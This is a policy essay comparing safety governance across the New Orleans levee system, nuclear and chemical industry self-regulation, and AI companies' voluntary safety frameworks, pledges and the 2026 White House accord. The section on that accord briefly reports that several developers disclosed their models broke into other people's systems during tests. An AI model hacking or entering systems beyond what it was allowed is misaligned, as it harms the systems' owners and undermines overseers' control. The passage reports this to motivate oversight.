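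At about 6.30 in the morning, a panel of the I-wall on the 17th Street Canal began to move while the water was about five feet below the top of the wall. By 9 o'clock the wall had fully breached, and the gap grew to 450 feet wide. The London Avenue Canal broke in two places, with the water more than four feet below the design level. The three breaches caused at least $27 billion in property damage in the city's main basin. These walls were complete, so unfinished work cannot explain their failure.

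The rising water made the floodwalls lean away from the canal, which opened a narrow gap between the steel and the soil on the canal side. Water filled the gap within minutes and pressed on the whole buried length of the steel and on the soil underneath, which was soft clay at 17th Street and sand at London Avenue. The soil could not resist the pressure, and the walls gave way.

The Corps had come close to discovering this in 1985, when its engineers built a test wall in similar soft soil in the Atchafalaya basin, west of New Orleans, and loaded it with water. A gap opened there too, but the engineers didn't see it because they had covered that spot with a tarpaulin for safety and to stop leaks. They concluded that driving the steel deeper than a certain point wasted money. In December 1987 the regional headquarters issued new guidance to the New Orleans office, which then used a depth of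 17 feet where it should have used between 31 and 46. The change saved about $100 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the later damage from the three breaches.

Nobody outside the Corps reviewed the test. The research station that might have arranged a review once had a permanent board of outside consultants on soils and foundations, but the Corps ended the board in 1978 to save money. In *Flood damage after Katrina could have been prevented, expert says* (2015), J. David Rogers, a geological engineer who helped lead the independent investigation, says such a board could have prevented the flooding. That is plausible, but only if a reviewer had asked what was happening under the tarpaulin.

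### The dispute over blame

After the storm, senior Corps officials accepted that the Corps was responsible for the system but said local officials had contributed to the disaster. They said the Corps had wanted gates at the mouths of the canals, which would have kept the surge out of the city, but the Orleans Levee Board had blocked them. The independent team largely accepted this account in 2006. It blamed poor relations between the levee board and the water board, which ran the pumps.

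Nine years later two of that team's leaders, Rogers and Raymond Seed, withdrew the charge. Minutes of the levee board's meetings, which the team had lacked, showed that the Corps itself had recommended walls for the 17th Street Canal, where they cost about as much as gates. On the other two canals the Corps preferred gates, which were far cheaper there. The levee board and the water board worried that closed gates would stop the pumps from clearing rainwater during a hurricane. The gates were also an untried design that had failed in a model test. The levee board hired a lobbyist, and Congress ordered walls on the other two canals as well, with the federal government paying 70 per cent of the cost.

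The board's preference for walls mattered because walls along the canals exposed many more miles of defences to the surge than gates at the mouths would have, which meant more places where a weak section could fail. But Rogers and colleagues found no evidence that anyone at the Corps or the board understood this at the time. The Corps could also have built the walls on steel that was long enough.

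The paper deals mainly with the canals, so it doesn't rule out faults by the local boards elsewhere. One of its four authors belongs to Levees.org, a group that campaigns to hold the Corps responsible, but Rogers and Seed were correcting their own earlier finding, which people rarely do without good reason.

Newspapers had also criticised the annual levee inspections, which were often quick drives followed by lunch for 40 to 60 people. A slower inspection of the surface would not have revealed how deep the steel went. Others blamed environmentalists, whose lawsuit had in 1977 stopped an earlier plan for sea gates at the entrances to the lake. Corps staff told Mittal that that plan would have made the flooding worse, because the surge would have come over the gates and then over lower levees along the lake.

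In 2008 a federal judge, Stanwood Duval, held the Corps responsible for the collapse of the canal walls. He dismissed the case, however, because the 1928 Flood Control Act, which had given the Corps control of the Mississippi works, also protected the federal government from paying for flood damage. In a separate case about a shipping channel, Duval ruled against the Corps in 2009. An appeals court upheld that ruling in March 2012 but reversed itself six months later. The Orleans levee district, by contrast, settled a lawsuit for $5 million, which its insurers paid, although Rogers and colleagues found no evidence that the district's maintenance had contributed to the canal failures.

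### The reforms and the rebuilt system

Before Katrina, five levee districts worked with the Corps across greater New Orleans. Afterwards, two regional authorities, one on each side of the Mississippi, replaced the districts' boards, and state law required members to have expertise in fields such as hydrology and civil engineering. Congress insisted that Louisiana deal with the Corps through a single state agency, which the state created in 2006. In 2007 Congress required independent experts to review the Corps's largest projects and the safety of its flood defences.

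The Corps replaced the broken I-walls with T-walls and put gates at the mouths of the drainage canals. This time it added large pumps to remove rainwater when the gates were shut. The taskforce estimated in 2009 that the new defences would cut the chance of death from flooding by 97 per cent and direct property damage by 93 per cent, compared with conditions in Katrina, even if the pumps worked at only half capacity. In 2021 the system kept out Hurricane Ida's surge, though it was a milder test for the city than Katrina's.

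Rebuilding cost about $14 billion, according to Asteur en Louisiane's *La Nouvelle-Orléans étudie le renforcement de ses digues face aux risques climatiques* (2026). The new system is meant to withstand a flood with a 1 in 100 chance each year. On paper this is a lower standard than the 1 in 200 of 1965, although the older figure relied on much cruder hurricane estimates. It is far lower than the 1 in 10,000 that the Dutch chose for their crowded western provinces after 1953. The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *New Orleans Levee Systems* (2006) compared the city's earlier defences with American dams and judged the dams roughly 1,000 times more reliable. It saw no good reason for the difference, since few dams threaten so many people.

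The new levees are sinking as well. In 2019 the Corps warned that the risk to the city would grow without continued work to raise them. The authorities are now considering a three-year, roughly $3 million study of what it would take to reach 1-in-200 protection on the east bank, but funding for the work itself is not guaranteed. The levees also depend on marshes outside them. *A shrinking strip of New Orleans marsh helps protect 1.5 million people* (Baurick, 2026) quotes a state official who thinks the system would be much more vulnerable without the marsh between the lake and the Gulf. Louisiana hopes to begin a $101 million project next year to restore part of that marsh.

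### Would a stronger authority have prevented it?

A supporter of central authority could answer that New Orleans never really had one. The Corps controlled the designs and the official inspections, but it depended on Congress for money and on the districts for upkeep. A House committee, which the Independent Levee Investigation Team quotes, found that nobody at any level of government seemed to be looking after the whole system.

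This is a good answer for the low stretches and the bad joints, where the failures were in inspecting and paying, jobs that several bodies shared or no one did properly. A body with steady funding and a clear duty to measure the levees every few years would probably have noticed that the Inner Harbor walls had sunk, and raised them. It might also have settled the argument over the gap at Orleans Avenue.

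More power over Congress or the levee districts would not have corrected the Corps's mistake about the steel in the 17th Street and London Avenue walls. The Corps ran the test, wrote the rule, approved the designs and had enough money to finish the walls. Its central guidance spread the mistake along the canals. An independent reviewer with access to the test results would have had a better chance of catching it.

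Central authority was therefore not enough in New Orleans, even for the task the Corps controlled most fully. Similarly, if a single agency wrote the safety tests for AI developers, auditors who checked only whether developers had passed would miss any mistake in the tests. Somebody independent of the agency would also have to check the tests.

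## Industries that policed themselves: US nuclear plants and chemical makers

In New Orleans, one federal agency designed the hurricane defences, and nobody outside it checked the designs properly. The American nuclear and chemical industries tried something close to the reverse. After accidents made the public distrust them, the companies in each industry wrote a common safety standard and promised to follow it. They joined voluntarily, and no law obliged them to meet the standard. The nuclear regime has a very good reputation, but the chemical one does not, at least for its first decade.

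### How the nuclear institute works

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December, the owners of US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a panel that President Jimmy Carter had set up, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of what followed, is named for the owners' position. A company that ran its own reactors perfectly could still lose them if an accident at another company turned the public against nuclear power.

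A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners then pressed the two companies to settle (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

INPO writes the performance standards and inspects the plants. Roughly every two years, a team of its own inspectors and experienced staff from other companies visits each plant and watches people work. Between visits, INPO tracks data such as the condition of individual components and how steadily a reactor has run. If it finds a large enough gap, it tells the plant what to improve. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier's (2026) interview with one of its executives, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*.

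INPO gives each plant a score, where 1 is the best and 4 indicates serious problems. It doesn't publish the scores, but it shows them to the chief executives of all the member companies at a yearly meeting. Executives whose plants did badly therefore have to face the other executives, whose businesses those plants endanger.

A low score can also cost an owner money. The owners' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to their plants. Trout reports that an owner must belong to INPO to buy a policy, and that the insurer uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. Federal rules require owners to carry property insurance, so leaving INPO would be difficult even though membership is voluntary.

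The owners also share the cost of harm to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each must pay an extra premium after a major accident at any owner's plant. Reddy sees this as a strong reason for them to watch one another. But Congress added that rule in 1975, and it did not lead the owners to set up anything like INPO before Three Mile Island.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can also shut them down. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper mainly about the chemical industry, King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC INPO's assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

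### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's influence came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. *Peach Bottom Chronology*, by the watchdog group TMIA, quotes a December 1984 INPO evaluation that found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding. In 1985 a federal inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

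The company drew up a recovery plan, but INPO thought the real problem was senior management. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, said so in a scathing letter to the company, and the letter also reached the NRC. The chief executive and the chief operating officer left that year, and the plant began to restart in 1989. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO orchestrated the removal of a plant owner's two top executives by passing damning information to the NRC. Trout does not name the owner, but the details match Peach Bottom.

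Private pressure had already failed for more than two years in this case, which people often cite to show how strong peer pressure can be. INPO's 1984 finding was accurate, but the company apparently tolerated it. By 1988 the plant was closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it, so INPO's low opinion of its executives had become very damaging. INPO seems to have understood the management problem better than the NRC did, but its opinion carried much more weight once the NRC had closed the plant.

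### How much better the plants became

In 1980, US reactors generated about 56 per cent of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. By 2009 the figure was 90.5 per cent, according to federal data in a consultant's slides (Mary Jo Rogers, 2011, *Oil & Gas Operational Reliability & Safety*). This measures reliability more directly than safety, but the two are related because badly maintained reactors tend to shut down unexpectedly. The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island.

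It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. After 1979 the NRC also tightened its rules and stationed more inspectors at the plants. Later, owners learned to refuel less often, and specialist companies bought many plants.

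The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That is strong testimony from a regulator, but Nieh is not quite impartial, because he has used the industry's safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections.

An average also can't show whether all the plants were equally safe. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant for years without finding the damage.

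### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme also began with a shared reputation. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The companies could do little about this on their own, because most people did not distinguish between them. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that Dow found people within six kilometres of its Canadian plants had specific opinions about Dow. But King and Lenox report that people further away tended to judge the industry as a whole.

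In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes like this only where citizens and government already distrusted the industry. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of programme a company should run but let it choose its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

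Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law, which forbids many kinds of agreement between competitors, also limited the penalties the association could impose.

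*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways a programme like this can go wrong. Dirty companies may join to look cleaner (adverse selection), then do less than they promised because nobody is checking (moral hazard). Companies that stay out can still benefit from the industry's better reputation (free riding).

### Did members clean up faster?

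King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large firms and owned about a third of the plants.

The data came from the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants must report their emissions. Since a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, the researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

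E = Σ w_c e_c,

where e_c is the number of pounds of chemical c that a plant released and w_c is its weight. The weight is 1 divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that a company must report. For the most toxic chemicals, that is one pound. For isopropyl alcohol, it is 5,000, so 5,000 pounds of the alcohol count the same as one pound of those chemicals.

Next they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its sector that year. If the normal amount is E*, then

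relative emissions = E − E*.

A plant that would normally emit 100 units but emitted 130 was therefore 30 units dirtier than expected. The researchers put these differences on a common scale, averaged them across each firm's plants, and measured how each firm's average changed from year to year.

Large firms, well-known firms and firms that were dirtier than others in their sectors were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and fell faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme.

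King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each firm or plant only with itself over time. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But this test could measure the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. There is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed improvement down.

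Economists who later studied the years from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, after trying to account for the kind of firm that chose to join. In related work, they found that membership reduced accidents. Both results could be right, because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while slightly higher emissions may be visible only to someone who analyses a federal database.

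By 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had replaced the codes with a management system and begun to require outside certification. Replying to critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the council cited this system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The studies of members' pollution end before these changes, so they cannot show whether certification worked. An auditor of a management system mainly checks that a company sets targets and follows them up, so a company with easy targets could still pass.

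### Why the nuclear regime worked better

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The industry's institute | The trade association, with each company choosing its own targets |
| Inspecting | INPO staff and people from other companies | Each company inspected itself |
| Punishing | Low scores before all the chief executives, higher premiums, and the NRC as a last resort | Gentle pressure, with expulsion possible but unused |
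| Paying | Member companies | Member companies |
| How even the result was | Better on average, but at least one dangerous weakness went unnoticed | Members started dirtier than their sectors and did not catch up faster |

King and Lenox also mention that INPO had fewer members, so a poor performer was more likely to be noticed, and that nuclear utilities competed much less with one another. In the 1980s, a typical utility had a local monopoly and state regulators set its prices, so it did not lose customers to a rival by closing a reactor for repairs. In the game with two dike owners, a utility would have gained little extra by skipping the work, and the utilities mainly needed assurance that the others would do their part.

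The two industries also differed in how one company's failure hurt the others. A serious reactor accident could close other companies' reactors. Pollution from a chemical plant harmed its neighbours, but it hurt other chemical companies only through their reputation. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can repair a reputation by changing perceptions without fixing the problem. They suggest that self-regulation may need explicit penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result.

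The two industries differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Peach Bottom suggests that the regulator was essential, and the next few years may test this further. Dozens of companies now want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, although others said they might join. One of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

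The oil industry has already tried to copy INPO. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the worst offshore oil spill in US history, the president's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered the nuclear model. *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of the commission's report, called for better government oversight but described a change in the industry's own safety culture as most crucial. Oil companies created a safety centre in 2011, but they put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying organisation. The commission had wanted a body independent of the institute.

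### A similar body for AI

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) drew lessons from nuclear power and aviation and concluded that voluntary industry bodies could do important work on AI safety. But the two most detailed proposals of 2026 are modeled on finance.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers. It writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or ban them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules. A firm can leave FINRA only by giving up the brokerage business, so FINRA is closer to a Dutch water board than to Responsible Care, even though people call it self-regulatory.

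In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) wants Congress to require frontier developers to join an industry self-regulatory body. He would build it from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association to which every major American developer except xAI belonged in April 2026. Its members would fund it through fees, and a new federal agency would supervise it. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological danger, the company would have to run further tests before release. A company that skipped them could be fined and have its model suspended. Because the law would require all of them to take part, the companies could agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law.

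The other proposal came in July 2026 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests a body that would get most of its money from industry and have independent experts on its board. Google DeepMind would be a member. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

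Several of Hassabis's rivals praised the idea, but not everyone wants the industry in charge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, while Sam Altman of OpenAI favours an international forum under American leadership. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the scheme compulsory.

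Critics of FINRA say it is too lenient on the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a former head of enforcement who thought FINRA's fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, though a consulting firm counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify. An AI body would have far fewer members, each with far more political influence. Large developers could also push for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Thomas thinks this matters less in AI because training a frontier model already costs billions.

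*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes splitting up the work to address the conflict of interest. Only money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standard. AI companies could fund shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would do the testing. This would avoid part of the trouble in New Orleans, where the body that wrote a test was also the only one to judge whether it worked.

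Trout's proposal is closer to the nuclear model. Congress would require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they owned together, and the insurer would inspect them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has a commercial interest in the proposal. The insurer would have to set premiums for disasters that have never happened.

AI developers meet one condition for such a body to work well, which is that its members be few and visible. Thomas expects about a dozen. They partly meet the condition that one member's failure damages the others. Trout argues that customers can compare the everyday reliability of AI products but cannot judge the risk of a catastrophe, so one developer's disaster could ruin the reputation of all. Smaller failures do less damage to other developers and may even bring them customers.

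AI companies compete much more fiercely than nuclear utilities did, and RAND, a research organisation, cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation will keep frontier AI secure. Rivalry also makes peer inspection harder, because an engineer who examined a rival's unreleased model could learn a great deal that would help win customers, whereas an engineer on loan to another utility could study its control room without learning much of that kind.

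Outside inspectors could avoid that problem, but they would need guaranteed access. Nguyen and colleagues write that AI companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Inspectors also have no settled science for judging whether a model is safe.

AI developers mostly face no credible penalty. The Frontier Model Forum has no legal power over its members, and the White House accord is voluntary. No federal agency licenses AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. The government did intervene twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Axios describes these interventions as improvised, and a developer cannot easily prepare for a penalty if nobody has written down what would trigger it.

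## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, 2024 to 2026

AI developers have made many written safety promises, even though no federal agency licenses their models. The broadest set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in May 2024, when Britain and South Korea hosted an international AI summit in Seoul. Four more companies joined later. The signatories included the leading American developers and companies from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

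Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable unless it could reduce them, and explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. If it couldn't, the company promised in the extreme case not to develop or deploy the model at all.

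The companies shared an outline, but each chose its own thresholds, much as if each of the ten villages had promised to set and publish a height for its own stretch of levee. Nobody was assigned to inspect the work, and a company that missed the deadline risked little more than embarrassment. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

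Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They based the criteria largely on practice in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

The researchers looked for "if-then" rules. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in making a pathogen, then the company's filters must block at least 99 out of 100 requests for that help. If the filters cannot do this, the company should hold the model back. The researchers also looked for the reasoning behind the numbers and for someone inside the company with the authority to enforce the rule.

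If s_ik is company i's score on criterion k, and w_k is the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1, the company's overall score is

S_i = Σ w_k s_ik.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

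C = Σ w_k max(s_ik).

Suppose two companies are scored on two equally weighted criteria. One scores 80 and 0, and the other scores 0 and 60, so their overall scores are 40 and 30. A company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 70. For the twelve real companies, the same calculation gave 54 per cent, three times the median overall score.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
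|---|---|---|
| Finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring them and deciding how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

The gap was widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices already used by other AI companies or older industries. Risk measurement had the lowest upper limit, probably because some of the methods do not exist yet.

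Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a score of 18 per cent does not measure how safe a company is. A company that tests carefully but writes little would score badly, and one that publishes an impressive framework but ignores it would score well. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge how well the promised measure would work. Some of the scoring was subjective, and the criteria came from an earlier proposal by one of them. Aviation and nuclear power have also had decades to develop their rules.

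A weighted average can also hide a serious weakness. Excellent board oversight does not make up for security so poor that someone can steal the model. The company with the lowest score is not necessarily the most worrying. Cohere's models are less capable than the leaders', so a gap in its framework probably matters less than the same gap at OpenAI or Google.

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on unmeasurable words like "severe". Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. For loss of control, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for overseeing risk.

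The wording often left companies free to do as they liked. Most frameworks attached phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who could make or veto the decision. The researchers concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping companies improve their own methods than to letting outsiders hold them to account. It is much easier for an auditor to establish that a company did not pause than that it broke a promise to consider pausing "as appropriate".

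### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Several companies measure the danger of their models against what competitors already offer, and SaferAI researchers warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. If each company allows itself to release a model that makes the existing danger up to 10 per cent worse, ten releases at that limit would raise the danger to about 2.6 times its original level without any company breaking its rule.

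OpenAI adopted a different kind of clause that depends on rivals' actions in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

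A reasonable argument for clauses like this is that, under the weakest-link rule, a company protects few people by refusing to help a would-be bioweapon maker who already gets help from a rival's model.

However, the risk of loss of control at least partly adds up across companies, so a company that copies a careless rival's approach to it increases the overall chance of disaster.

The clause also depends on companies judging one another correctly. If one company wrongly decides that a second has dropped its safeguards, and drops its own in response, the second then has a real reason to do the same. A dike owner can measure a neighbour's bank, but AI companies rarely see how well a rival's safeguards work. An outside auditor that both companies trusted would make such mistakes less likely.

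### Promises that changed

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. Some changes are sensible, since a test that was informative two years ago may be useless now. But companies did not always publish a list of changes with reasons, so outsiders could not easily tell which changes were improvements and which weakened the commitments.

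The revisions of 2026 weakened some commitments and strengthened others. Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, had committed it to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in February 2026, the company no longer made that promise unconditionally. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular reports on the risks of its models. Its main argument was that if careful developers paused while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

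That is a weakest-link argument, and it may well be correct. Even so, the company that scored highest in SaferAI's study decided, about two months after the study appeared, that it could not keep its most demanding promise alone. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether restraint would have put the company at too great a disadvantage against competitors, as in the prisoner's dilemma between two dike owners, or whether the company overestimated that disadvantage.

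OpenAI, by contrast, added safety rules in November 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described a new requirement for safety cases, which are arguments backed by evidence that a model is safe enough, and new reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release. OpenAI could drop these rules as freely as it adopted them, whereas a Dutch landowner who thought his share of the dike unreasonable could not rewrite his duty and could escape it only by giving up the land.

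### How far companies kept an earlier set of pledges

The best evidence on whether companies keep their promises concerns an older set of pledges, which the White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September and Apple the following year. The companies made eight promises, including to test models before release, to protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and to report publicly on what their models could do.

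Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, with eleven companies scoring zero.

These scores depend on what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so some of the zeros may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than neglect. But a rival reading the same public record could not tell which, so the pledge gave it little assurance. The study recommended that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

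The results also varied widely, although all sixteen companies had made the same eight promises. Signing the same text seems to do little to make companies act alike when nobody checks whether they comply.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed another set of promises at the White House, after a summer in which several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems during tests. President Trump also signed the document, which is titled both "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.

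The idea for the pledge came from one of the companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was sitting next to him, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support.

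The text is about a page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
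2. give an internal team the power to check that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving the reports and making sure that problems are fixed.

Three of the four commitments concern governance, where SaferAI had found the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. If the companies carry them out, several of the lowest scores in SaferAI's study should rise. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in that it sets no limit on acceptable risk and does not commit any company to withholding a dangerous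 model.

The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Both companies have their own safety frameworks, but the accord has no way to bring them in. The absence of developers outside the United States is a larger gap.

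### One minimum standard or six

The original accord had no timetable. On 3 December 2026, the companies agreed one with the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump set up to oversee the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates:

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, take on an outside auditor, and publish a roadmap with dates for its technical controls |
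| January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect, and try to convene an independent board committee to review how well it is complying |

The January minimum does not appear to be a shared safety standard. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement in which the six signatories commit to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Each company sets its own internal standards, and nothing in the published wording requires the six to match. Unless the companies agree on something more before January, there will therefore be six separate standards.

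The six companies could still agree on a common text. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that they also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to compare their minimums and adopt the strictest rule on each point, much like SaferAI's peer ceiling, or they could settle on whatever the most reluctant member would accept. The accord has no rule for choosing between these outcomes, and no neutral party has the power to write a common text if the companies fail to.

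Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor will start without a finished standard to audit against. This could be useful if the auditor helps make the standard measurable, but the auditor would then be less independent when judging whether the standard is any good. That was part of the problem with the Army Corps of Engineers in New Orleans.

Auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the board committees need only "aim" to meet. Because the promise is to publish a roadmap, a company could meet every December deadline before its technical controls exist.

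### Who checks the auditors

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. A company can replace an auditor it finds too demanding. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board.

Two people who audit technology companies have publicly objected to this arrangement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a giant loophole and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary tagged with the name of another audit firm, A-LIGN, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from cheaper competitors who don't. The objection may still be right even though Schellman sells AI assurance services and established firms can gain from rules that keep out newcomers.

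An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues changed this system for some of the factories, as they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

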